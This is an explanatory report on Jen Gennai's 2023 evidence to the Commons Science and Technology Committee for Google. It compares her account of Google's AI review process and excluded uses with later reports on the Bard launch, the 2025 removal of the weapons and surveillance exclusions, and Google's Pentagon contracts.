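# Jen Gennai's 2023 evidence for Google to the Commons inquiry on AI governance

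## What was the hearing of 22 February 2023, and why was Google there?

On Wednesday 22 February 2023, Jen Gennai, Google's Director of Responsible Innovation, answered questions from the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee about how Google governs its use of artificial intelligence. Executives from Microsoft and BT appeared with her, as part of the committee's inquiry into the governance of AI. The hearing took place about three months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT. Gennai had founded the Google team that checked products against the company's AI Principles, its rules for developing and using AI, first published in June 2018. She told MPs how those checks worked, which uses of AI Google had ruled out and what kind of regulation it would support.

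### Select committees and the standing of oral evidence

A select committee is a group of MPs from different parties who examine a subject, usually the work of one government department. It chooses a topic, invites written submissions, questions witnesses in person and then normally publishes a report with recommendations. The committee cannot make anyone act on them, but the government should reply formally within two months, according to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022).

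Oral evidence is the answers witnesses give in person. The committee publishes it as a transcript with numbered questions. The numbering continues from one session of an inquiry to the next, so Gennai's session covers Q97 to Q173.

Committees can require witnesses to give evidence on oath, but they rarely do. A sworn witness who lies can be prosecuted for perjury. No oath appears in the transcript of Gennai's session, the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Unsworn witnesses must still be honest. Knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt of the House (an act that obstructs Parliament's work), and the Committee of Privileges can investigate it.

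The penalty for misleading a committee is much less clear. According to an older BBC article, *How can select committees avoid being misled?*, the latest precedent in Erskine May, the standard handbook of parliamentary procedure, dated from 1946-47. Witnesses who defy an order to attend are in a similar position. They risk a formal admonishment, but Parliament's power to fine or imprison them is theoretical, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*. Parliamentary privilege also prevents anyone from basing a civil or criminal case on what witnesses tell a committee. For a company, the practical risk of a misleading answer is probably embarrassment, because the words stay on the public record under the witness's name.

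Aaron Bell, who chaired the session, asked Hugh Milward, the Microsoft witness, to follow up in writing when Milward did not know whether the people testing Microsoft's chatbot were a diverse group (Q133). No MP asked Gennai for further information or documents.

### The inquiry and the committee's change of name

The committee launched the inquiry on 20 October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. It wanted to examine the effects of AI on society and the economy, whether and how to regulate the technology, and the government's proposals, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (August 2023). The February hearing, the second session, took place in Portcullis House, Westminster, under the reference HC 945. The transcript came out two days later and the inquiry stayed open until 28 May 2024, according to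 UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023).

The interim report and the transcript give the committee different names. On 27 March 2023 the Commons agreed to rename it, from 26 April, to match the government's new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Under the motion, printed in Hansard's *Monday 27th March 2023* (2023), all the old committee's work in that Parliament counted as the renamed committee's.

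The longer name lasted a little over three years. In July 2026 it was announced that the department would close, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's notice of a hearing on the subject, *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The Commons was to restore the old name in September, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), and the committee was using it again by 15 October, in the Science and Technology Committee's *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026).

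Bell, a Conservative MP, took the chair on 22 February because the regular chair, Greg Clark, was in another committee, taking through a bill on sex-based harassment in public. Clark arrived during the second panel, so he asked the companies no questions. Gennai's questioners were Bell, Katherine Fletcher and Stephen Metcalfe, all Conservatives, and Dawn Butler and Graham Stringer of Labour. Metcalfe declared an interest as co-chair of the all-party parliamentary group on AI.

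### Why the committee called Google

The committee wanted to question the companies about their use of AI, where the technology might go and how to regulate it. Its notice of the session, the Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), also mentioned recent news about each company. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January. BT had said in 2022 that it wanted "AI-led operations" by 2025. Google had announced Bard, which it described as an experimental conversational AI service, in February.

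Google was publicly behind Microsoft on chatbots. It had announced Bard on 6 February but did not open it to the public until March, and its staff disagreed about whether it was ready. Microsoft was already letting people from a waiting list use ChatGPT's technology in its search engine, Bing. Milward alluded to a journalist's long conversation with the Bing chatbot, called the result "concerning" and said Microsoft had been able to change the system very quickly afterwards (Q101-102). He also said that Google had defined internet search until then, and that Microsoft now saw a chance to do it differently.

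Bell said people had used ChatGPT to generate speeches in the Commons, and that the new science department had already received requests to use it for briefing material (Q101, Q105). When he asked whether the companies were in an arms race, Adrian Joseph of BT said the race had been going on for 10 or 20 years and had recently intensified. Joseph listed pairings of large companies with AI start-ups (Microsoft with OpenAI, Google with Anthropic) and noted that shares in the Chinese search company Baidu had risen 15% the day before on news of its plans for chatbot-style search (Q108).

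Before turning to Joseph, Bell had asked Gennai how Google had responded to tools such as ChatGPT, and how else it used AI (Q106). She answered the second part, saying that Google had been building AI into its products for about two decades, including Search, Translate, spam removal in Gmail and fraud detection. When Stringer asked whether ChatGPT and Bard were the main areas of future growth, she called generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request, one "pillar" among many. She also talked about cooling data centres with less energy and water, and about customer support for business clients (Q116).

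Gennai never mentioned Bard by name at the hearing. She described Google's wider use of AI in answer to a question from the committee, but told MPs little about the product that had put Google in the news.

### The company witnesses and Gennai's job

Each company sent a different kind of executive. Milward was general manager for corporate, external and legal affairs at Microsoft UK, with a background in politics and reputation management. Joseph was BT's chief data and AI officer. He had earlier worked in data and cloud roles at Google, and sat on the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government. Gennai was the only one whose whole job was the responsible use of AI. "I am hired to be the one who worries," she told Metcalfe (Q134). The committee had planned an hour for their joint panel, and Gennai spoke on 15 of its 47 numbered questions.

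Bell introduced her as the founder and leader of Google's Responsible Innovation team, whose purpose was to put the AI Principles into practice so that products "have fair and ethical outcomes on individuals and society broadly" (Q97). The quoted phrase matches Google's biography of her, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Before taking that role, she had led user research in Trust and Safety, the part of Google that deals with fraud and abuse, and had founded a team that tested products for fairness. She had been at Google for 15 years by its 2022 developer conference, according to her speaker's page, *Jen Gennai*.

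Jana (2022), who was on Gennai's team at the time, interviewed her for Google's blog in *Lift as you lead*. Gennai recalled that her managers decided in 2016 that they wanted a company-wide group on the social benefits of AI. In 2017 she joined the people writing the AI Principles, and in 2018 she set up Responsible Innovation to apply them.

Gennai's team included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, lawyers and user researchers. They set policy and assessed products, while a separate research group under Marian Croak, a Google engineering executive, built technical tools. Together the two groups had more than 200 people. Gennai's degree is in management and information systems, not computer science, according to HubSpot's interview with her, *Name Dropping*. She said in the interview that she avoided calling her staff the "ethics" team because the word might suggest that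 colleagues were being unethical, and she made the same point to MPs (Q124).

These accounts, which come from Google and Gennai, are good evidence of the team's purpose, but they do not settle how much power it had over a product the company was in a hurry to launch. The team was part of the office of compliance and integrity, within Google's global affairs division, according to OODA Loop's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, a digest of reporting from early 2024. By then, unnamed sources said, Gennai had suddenly left the role. She later became head of risk and responsible AI at the firm T3, according to *Jen Gennai*, her speaker profile on Sessionize.

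### Gennai's claim that AI governance was ahead of the early internet

Bell opened by asking all three witnesses how far along AI was in its development. He compared it with the internet about 25 years earlier, when services such as Napster, which let people share music files, had begun to disrupt whole industries. Milward talked of a new industrial revolution. Gennai was more measured, saying that AI had been in development for decades and had gone through "winters" in which it fell out of favour because people could not see what problems it would solve.

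She said the potential of AI was still unfolding, but "the governance is where the maturity is actually further along" than it had been in the internet age (Q98). She attributed this to how much people had learned about guardrails and about developing and deploying AI responsibly.

The claim is hard to test because Gennai offered no measure of maturity and did not say whether she meant companies' internal rules, the law or both. It is plausible for internal rules, since Google had published principles and had a team to apply them before chatbots reached a mass public. The law was less developed. The UK government had not yet published its white paper on regulating AI, which Wendy Hall, a witness on the second panel, expected the following month. Gennai's answer also did not address the possibility that companies could fail to follow well-developed rules under commercial pressure.

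Joseph, speaking next, called AI "still such an immature and not fully understood technology" (Q99). He was describing the technology and Gennai was describing its governance, so they did not directly contradict each other. But rules for a technology can only be so mature if its makers do not fully understand it. The committee was less confident than Gennai. Its interim report quoted her remarks about AI's ups and downs as history, and its summary warned that governance could be "left irretrievably behind by the pace of technological innovation".

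### What Hall and Shadbolt made of the companies

Two professors followed. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, had co-written a review of the UK's AI industry for the government in 2017 and sat on the AI Council with Joseph. Sir Nigel Shadbolt of the University of Oxford had worked on AI since the late 1970s and chaired the Open Data Institute, which he had founded with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Bell asked Hall whether the big technology companies were "taking the risks of AI seriously enough" (Q145).

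Hall talked about Britain's position in the industry and did not answer Bell's yes-or-no question about the companies' attitude to risk. She recommended Joseph's evidence to the committee and argued that Britain needed its own large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns from huge quantities of text. She said such a model could be very powerful if it learned from trustworthy health service data, and questioned whether the country should depend on foreign technology for that. She also said China was building its own models.

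Bell asked Shadbolt more bluntly whether big tech was being "a little bit blasé" (Q146). Shadbolt thought the panel "very informed" and was encouraged that the witnesses were "alert to the issues". He then said that the growth of data and computing power should make people think hard about regulation, and that university researchers risked being left behind because they lacked organised access to enough computing power.

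His answer was favourable to the companies, but he based it on an hour of conversation and had not examined how Google or Microsoft handled risk. He did not single out Gennai's evidence. Later in the session he argued that university groups must be able to test these systems as hard as the companies' own researchers do, and pointed to the extraordinary testing that aircraft software goes through before anyone relies on it. Hall wanted audits of systems that cannot explain their own decisions, and an easy way for the public to report bias (Q152).

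## How did Gennai say Google reviews its AI, and did the reviews work that way?

Gennai told MPs that her team checked products during development, before launch and afterwards. Google's documents from the period support most of that description, but they give senior executives the final decision on the hardest cases. In April 2023, two months after the hearing, Bloomberg and the New York Times reported that Gennai had overruled or edited her reviewers' warnings about Bard.

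### The seven principles

Gennai called the AI Principles Google's "ethical charter" (Q107). She described seven of them as "aspirational" but named only a few (Q120). Google reprinted the full list in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Under it, Google's AI should:

1. Be socially beneficial.
2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias.
3. Be built and tested for safety.
4. Be accountable to people, with chances for feedback, explanation and appeal.
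5. Incorporate privacy design principles.
6. Uphold high standards of scientific excellence.
7. Be made available for uses that accord with these principles.

A separate list named four kinds of AI use that Google would not pursue.

The seven principles leave a lot to judgement. Under the first, Google would go ahead where the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", so a product with known risks could still pass. On the second, Google acknowledged that telling fair bias from unfair is not always simple, and that the answer differs between cultures. In practice, much depended on who made those judgements and when.

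### Training and central review

Dawn Butler asked the companies what they were doing to reduce the risks of AI (Q122). Gennai said Google's work fell into three areas, which she called "understanding and values", "monitoring and managing" and "infrastructure and scale" (Q124).

Gennai wanted everyone at Google to see responsible AI as part of their job, and said certain roles required courses in technology ethics and the AI Principles. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* says more than 32,000 employees had taken part in training on the principles since late 2019. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) says the company offered a self-study ethics course to all staff and included training in the induction of new technical employees. Google also ran an online puzzle game that tested whether people remembered the principles. This is evidence that the training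 reached many employees, but not that anyone built a product differently as a result.

Gennai's own team was responsible for monitoring and managing. She said it reviewed technology throughout its life and tested the data, the model and the output. After Butler asked Adrian Joseph of BT how his company avoided getting comfortable with a list of checks, Gennai said Google did so by not using formal checklists. Reviewers had a series of questions, and product teams had tools they were expected to use, but both varied with the product and its intended users.

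Google said that a team starting work on a model or product feature could take questions to experts or ask for fairness testing, and that it could request an AI Principles review before launch. Reviewers would then rate the risk and work with the team on anything they considered medium or high risk. They could approve the project, approve it with conditions or refuse approval.

To rate a risk, reviewers considered how bad the harm would be, how likely it was and how often it might happen. Google also asked them to consider the harm of not launching, for example when a medical tool might help patients who would otherwise go without. That is reasonable to ask about such a tool, but it also gives a product team an argument for launching almost anything useful.

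Gennai did not get to discuss "infrastructure and scale" because Butler moved on to misinformation. Gennai probably meant software. According to the same 2022 update, Google was building a central system that would eventually automate most of the technical checks it expected of product teams.

### Trying to break the product

Adversarial testing means trying to make a product fail or cause harm. Gennai said her team did this for each of the AI Principles in turn, much as security teams attack their own company's computers to find weak points (Q107). To test a product for fairness, for instance, they would try to make it produce unfairly biased results.

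In its 2022 update, Google gave the detailed example of Imagen and Parti, its tools for generating images from written descriptions. Reviewers saw that pictures of people could lead to deepfakes, pornography and harmful stereotypes, so Google blocked such pictures even in internal tests. Staff who tried the tools were disappointed, partly because other companies' tools could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 faces and checked whether existing software could pick out the realistic ones. The software worked well, so Google began allowing pictures of people as long as their faces weren't photorealistic.

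Google found that Imagen still tended to produce people with lighter skin and to portray jobs according to Western gender stereotypes, and decided not to release it at that point. By Google's account, a review therefore held back a product even though competitors already had equivalents. Google explained in its 2023 update that it had weighed the risk of deepfakes that year against the benefits to small businesses and creators, and had chosen to make realistic images of people available with filters and strict testing.

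Gennai said Google released products in phases because it was "really only once it gets into the real world" that the company could see how people would use them and what harm might follow (Q106). She said users then found problems for her team to investigate, which added to the adversarial tests (Q107).

When Butler pointed out that a generative AI system can predict the next word without understanding the sentence, Gennai agreed that "artificial intelligence" was a bit of a misnomer. She called hallucination, where a system makes things up in answer to an ordinary question, "an unsettled question at the moment" (Q125). She said Google had hundreds of researchers working on it and was adapting its reviews to check accuracy and fairness more closely.

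Phased release is sensible if the first group of users is small and understands the risks. It also means members of the public do some of the testing. Gennai did not say which faults Google would insist on fixing before that testing began.

### Bias, and a tool for measuring it

When Butler asked how Google built bias out of its systems, Gennai described work at three stages (Q127). Google first looked for groups that were missing from the data, such as speakers of languages with little text online. It then checked whether the model treated groups differently, and added data where it did. Shortly before launch, her team tested the finished product to see who got a worse experience, with help from civil rights and human rights groups.

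Google's translation research is an example of the early stages. Spanish often leaves out "he" or "she", so software that translates one sentence at a time into English has to guess. The researchers built a set of Wikipedia biographies of people whose gender was known, and used it to test a model that also used the surrounding sentences. Google said this model made 67% fewer gender mistakes than the older ones. The data covered one problem in three languages, and the researchers acknowledged that there were fewer biographies of non-binary people to draw on.

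When Butler asked whether we had to accept that bias could never be removed, Gennai said it was "very hard to say that there will ever be fully fair products" (Q128). She said testing should make products fairer than they would otherwise have been, and Google should keep monitoring them after launch. She mentioned Fairness Indicators, a tool Google had built for its own use and then offered to others through TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software.

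Gennai said the tool indicated "how fair your model is", which makes it sound like a single score. In fact it compares a model's error rates for different groups. Suppose a company tests a filter for abusive comments on 1,000 comments from each of two groups, half of them harmless and half abusive. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented results | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
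| Harmless comments wrongly blocked | 25 of 500 (5%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |
| Abusive comments missed | 75 of 500 (15%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| All mistakes | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The filter makes the same number of mistakes for both groups, but it is three times as likely to block a harmless comment from group B as one from group A. Making the filter less strict would block fewer harmless comments but let more abuse through. Software can measure the gap between the groups, but people at the company have to decide how large a gap to accept at launch. No MP asked Gennai what limit Google set.

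### Who could stop a launch

MPs also did not ask whether Gennai's team could stop a product. Google set out three levels of responsibility in its 2022 update. The first was the product teams, which had their own privacy and safety specialists. The second was Gennai's central team and specialist reviewers for areas such as health and cloud computing. The highest was the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives.

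Central reviewers gave "launch guidance", and most projects they reviewed could launch if the team followed their suggestions. The council took cases that might affect several products or set a precedent, and had to weigh ethical risks against business opportunities. Google said the council made the final decision on new applications that cut across product areas. A refusal from Gennai's reviewers therefore carried some weight, but the executives could overrule it on a product as important as a chatbot.

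Google had been cautious at first. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a language model that had gone through 11 AI Principles reviews by the time of the 2022 update. Google's review council had reviewed LaMDA twice that year and chosen careful development and testing over releasing it quickly.

Google said in 2022 that product teams "can request" a review, so on paper the process also relied on them to come forward. But Google said that in 2023 it reviewed every generative AI project, and that the total number of reviews had more than doubled to over 500.

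### The dispute over Bard

Bloomberg gave a very different account in April 2023. It had interviewed 18 current and former employees and seen internal documents, according to 9to5Google's *Googlers say Bard AI is 'useless'*. Google's leaders had responded to ChatGPT with a "code red" in December 2022 and become more willing to take risks. One employee said they believed the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

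That same month Gennai told her team that they might have to compromise to speed up Bard's launch, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*, which summarised the Bloomberg article. Products normally had to reach certain scores before release, including 100% in some areas, such as child safety. Endicott's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* quotes Gennai as reportedly saying that a fairness score that "might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" would do. The figure means little unless we know what it measured, because a product could pass 85% of its fairness tests and still fail badly for one group of people.

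In February an employee wrote in an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw it, according to Endicott. Staff had found that Bard gave potentially fatal advice on scuba diving and landing a plane. In March, reviewers on Gennai's team reported in a risk assessment that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Gennai overruled them, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, and Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

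The New York Times also reported in April that Gennai had edited the reviewers' assessment. She replied that she had added risks to it. She told Bloomberg that the launch was not her decision alone, and that a group of senior leaders had "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch". The conditions were further training, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers. Google said it was still investing in the teams that applied the AI Principles.

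Her replies and the newspaper reports could both be true, because she could have added risks to the document and also softened its conclusion. Settling the matter would require both versions of the document. Her point about senior leaders fits the structure Google had published, in which executives decided the biggest cases.

The allegation came up again in 2024, when a former employee spoke anonymously to Fox News Digital. The former employee said Gennai had edited the review and sent Bard on to the leadership despite the experts' warnings, according to Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*. Gennai argued that Bard was a preview and that these review steps were not typical for demos. Google called the claims old and inaccurate, and said they were the view of one former employee.

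The defence is a little hard to reconcile with Google's earlier practice. AI Test Kitchen, where the public could try experimental uses of LaMDA, went through several reviews in 2022. The former employee also said that product teams could refuse when reviewers asked them to run tests, and that requests for review came through an online form with no deadlines. One anonymous source is weak evidence for this, although a process that teams "can request" would allow it.

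### Which parts of the testimony the reports contradict

Gennai gave her evidence on 22 February, so events in March cannot have made it untrue at the time. The press reports also support some of it. Her team examined Bard before launch and found serious problems. Google then released Bard much as she had described, with a message telling users that "This is an experiment" and that they might see things "not up to par" (Q126).

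The December meeting is the main difficulty because it took place before the hearing. Gennai told Butler that when tests found people who were excluded or badly served, her team worked with product teams "to fix it" (Q127). If Bloomberg's account is right, she had already warned her team that Bard might launch with some problems unfixed. She did not tell MPs about this. Her remark that no product may ever be fully fair is consistent with a pass mark of 80 or 85%, but MPs would have understood it as a comment on the limits of the technology. They had no reason to think that Google was considering a lower standard to launch sooner.

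She also left out recent job cuts. Google had let go three members of its responsible AI staff in January, including the head of governance programmes, according to Canadian HR Reporter. The company was cutting 12,000 jobs at the time. No MP asked about staffing, and losing three people would not have disabled a group of more than 200.

On the available evidence, Gennai described a real process accurately but incompletely. She called her group "the central team" and said it was "accountable for the company" (Q124). That might easily suggest the group could block a launch, though she never claimed that it could.

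### The team after Bard

Google presented the move of Gennai's team to the compliance office in 2022 as a sign of maturity. In its 2023 update, the company said it was spreading its work on the AI Principles across different functions. In early 2024, around the time Gennai left, 90% of the team's members moved to Trust and Safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Employees questioned whether Google could still keep its promises on responsible AI.

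Most of the reviewers kept working at Google, but their team, which had its own founder and a single purpose, had become part of a much larger department. The former employee who spoke to Fox said the focus of the risk assessment had also shifted, from a model's possible effects on users to the risk it posed to the business. Google's general denial covered that claim too.

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published in the month the company rewrote its AI Principles, reorganised its account of the process around a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Google now describes a four-phase "AI Responsibility Lifecycle" that runs from early research to monitoring after launch. It uses automated adversarial tests alongside expert review, according to Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development*. This is close to what Gennai described in 2023,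 but software does more of the testing. The number of launches that reviewers had delayed or refused would be better evidence of their influence than a description of the process.

### Model cards as nutrition labels

Butler asked how the law could make sure companies took enough care (Q126). Gennai answered by describing the model cards and data cards Google already published. A model card is a short public document that explains an AI model's purpose, testing and limitations, and a data card does the same for a set of data. She compared them to the nutrition label on a cereal packet and said they used "real words" to explain what a model was meant to do.

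Google's reviews often led to a card. According to Google, the number that did so rose by 68% in a year. In 2023 the company also tried out a longer "system card", which covered a whole product and was meant for readers without technical training. The first, for the December 2023 version of Bard, listed its uses, safeguards and known weaknesses, including hallucination. Google said little about the training data beyond broad categories such as public web pages, books and code.

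Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April. In the meantime, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. She said Google had already tested the model for safety, including with adversarial testing.

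Google had used the same word, "experimental", to justify launching Bard. The word fairly describes an unfinished product, but people were using Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before Google published its model card. Food companies are legally required to print nutrition labels, which shoppers can read before they eat the food. Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing its card alongside the model in November 2025.

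## What did Gennai say Google would not build, and what became of that promise?

Gennai told MPs that Google would not pursue four kinds of AI use, including weapons and surveillance. Google's written list also had four exclusions, but it was narrower than she described. The company deleted the list in February 2025. In April 2026 it reportedly agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

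### An answer to a question about China

At the end of his questioning, Graham Stringer asked whether he should worry about these companies' AI products being released in China, which he called "a pretty appalling regime" (Q119). He then asked Milward about the use of Microsoft products to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China (Q120). Milward said Microsoft's licences restricted how customers could use its products. He said the same facial recognition software could find a missing child or a military target, so Microsoft could license one use and refuse the other.

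Gennai added to Milward's answer, although Stringer had not asked her. She encouraged the UK to help set global standards through bodies such as the G7 and ISO, the international standards organisation, and said Google also restricted how its technology could be used. She went further than Milward by saying that, besides seven "aspirational" principles, Google had "four guardrails", or "applications which we will not pursue". In the Science and Technology Committee's transcript, she says Google applied these guardrails during development and ensured that its technology was "not developed in any way that would support any of those use cases".

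### The spoken list and the written one

Google had published its list of four excluded applications in June 2018, in the same post as the seven principles. The table compares that list with what Gennai told MPs.

| Subject | Gennai's words (Q120) | Google's 2018 text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Technology that "overall causes harm" | Technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it, and with safety constraints |
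| Weapons | Technology that "can be used in weapons or a weapons system" | Weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to injure them |
| Surveillance | Technology "that supports surveillance, that violates international norms" | Technologies that gather or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" |
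| Human rights | Technology that "violates human rights" | Technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

The wording of the surveillance item may be partly a transcription problem. With a comma after "surveillance", Gennai seems to rule out all surveillance and, separately, anything that violates international norms. That makes five items, although she had just said there were four. Without the comma there are four, and the third matches Google's text. She probably meant to rule out only surveillance that violates international norms, but MPs in the room could have understood her either way.

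Gennai's wording on weapons was broader than Google's, and punctuation does not explain the difference. Google's text excluded a technology only if injuring people was its main purpose or the main point of how someone used it. Gennai's wording would rule out much of what Google makes, because even software that recognises objects in holiday photos can be used in a weapon. Her version has some support in the 2018 post, where Google said it was "not developing AI for use in weapons". But in the same sentence Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas. Its examples were cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. Gennai did not mention any of this work.

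An MP could therefore have concluded that Google sold nothing for surveillance, or that its technology could not end up in a weapon. The surveillance point mattered most because Stringer had asked about the repression of a minority. Under the written exclusion, Google had to decide which norms were internationally accepted and whether a customer was breaking them.

The MP might also not have realised that the list could change. Google's *AI Principles*, an undated PDF from before the rewriting, ends the four exclusions with a warning that "this list may evolve". Nobody asked Gennai about any of this. Joseph spoke next, and Bell then asked for shorter answers and moved on to Dawn Butler.

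### Why Google made the list

The exclusions came out of a dispute between Google and its staff. Google was a partner in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google said it would not renew the contract and published the principles days later.

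As Kelleher's headline suggests, some people found the pledge vague from the start. Others described it as broadly as Gennai later did. The Associated Press's *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2018) reported that Google would not use AI in applications "related to weapons", which is broader than Google's wording.

Project Nimbus was the main test of the pledge before the hearing. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion deal with Israel to build data centres there and provide cloud storage to public bodies. According to *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026), the contract barred both companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular government entities. In July 2022, seven months before Gennai gave evidence, The Intercept published leaked training materials indicating that Israeli government departments, including the defence ministry, had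 access to Google's full range of cloud AI tools. The tools could detect faces, track objects and carry out "sentiment analysis", which tries to work out people's feelings.

According to Breese, Google has said its work for Israel is not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence services. That statement describes the contract's purpose and does not rule out every military use. The leaked materials are evidence of which tools the ministry could use, but not of what it did with them.

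Google could defend Nimbus under its written principles, because under the seventh, reviewers had to consider whether the company was supplying general-purpose tools or building something for a particular customer. Nimbus is much harder to reconcile with Gennai's account, because a company that cannot refuse service to a particular ministry gives up some control over how that ministry uses the service. Stringer asked about repressive governments, and Nimbus would have been an obvious follow-up, but no MP raised it with Gennai.

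### The rewriting of February 2025

Google replaced the principles on 4 February 2025. *Responsible AI*, the company's post about its annual progress report, said it was updating them to focus on "three core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The post did not mention that Google had removed the four exclusions. Journalists discovered the removal by comparing the texts. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the section was missing, and Neowin found the weapons exclusion in an archived copy of the old page (*Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*).

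Google gave several reasons for the update. AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Governments and international bodies had published their own frameworks, and Google named the G7 and ISO, two of the bodies Gennai had recommended to MPs. Google also pointed to global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". A year later, Google (2026) said more briefly that the update reflected its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

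The first two reasons explain why a company might revise its principles, but not why it would drop a ban on weapons, since a general-purpose technology can still have forbidden uses. The argument about competition and national security explains the deletion better, because the old list could get in the way of defence work.

The new text, Google's *Our AI Principles*, commits the company to AI whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". It also promises "appropriate human oversight" in line with international law and human rights. The 2018 list had a similar balancing test, but only for technology that might cause overall harm. Its other three exclusions had no exception for useful products. Since 2025 Google has been able to weigh the benefits of a weapon or a surveillance system against the risks, as it would for any other product. Google said in its post that it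 would also consider whether a project needed specially developed technology or used what was already widely available, and that its terms of use still prohibited some uses, such as illegal ones.

Google's change of policy in 2025 did not make Gennai's evidence false. The exclusions were published policy on the day she spoke, and the copy Neowin found dates from 22 February 2024, exactly a year later. Google had adopted the policy voluntarily and was free to rewrite it. But her answer was inaccurate when she gave it, because she overstated the exclusion on weapons and because a company that sells general-purpose software cannot ensure that nobody will use it for the purposes she listed.

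### Google's military work in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting".

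In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

The agreement of April 2026 went further by extending Gemini to classified networks. The full contract is not public, but The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms. Under them, Google's models are "not intended for", and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who said this wording placed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full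 discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Google said it was proud to be one of many companies supporting national security, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It was also under commercial pressure to accept the Pentagon's terms. After Anthropic refused similar terms earlier in the year, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products.

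The 2018 exclusions might not have prevented this deal. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, so Google could have argued that the weapons exclusion didn't cover a general model, whatever the Pentagon did with it. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that models like Gemini were still too slow and too large to run inside something like a drone. But people can use a model to help choose targets without putting it in a weapon, and that might have counted as directly facilitating injury. The deal clearly conflicts with the promise as Gennai put it to MPs, since "any lawful government purpose" includes uses in weapons systems.

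Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, which cited Bloomberg. Reviewers, or the executives they advise, could apparently still stop a project that was plainly about weapons. But the decision covered only one competition, and Google has not published a rule that would require it to refuse similar work in future.

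Staff objected to the classified deal, as they had to Maven, but with less effect. More than 560 signed an open letter against it, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, and that number later grew to about a thousand. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made it harder for employees to organise.

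Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop the deal and then left. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner's account of that campaign, accuses powerful people and institutions of failing to keep their ethical promises under pressure. Turner also says Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, insisted that the AI Principles "haven't changed". That might be true of the principles since February 2025, but the ones Gennai described have changed.

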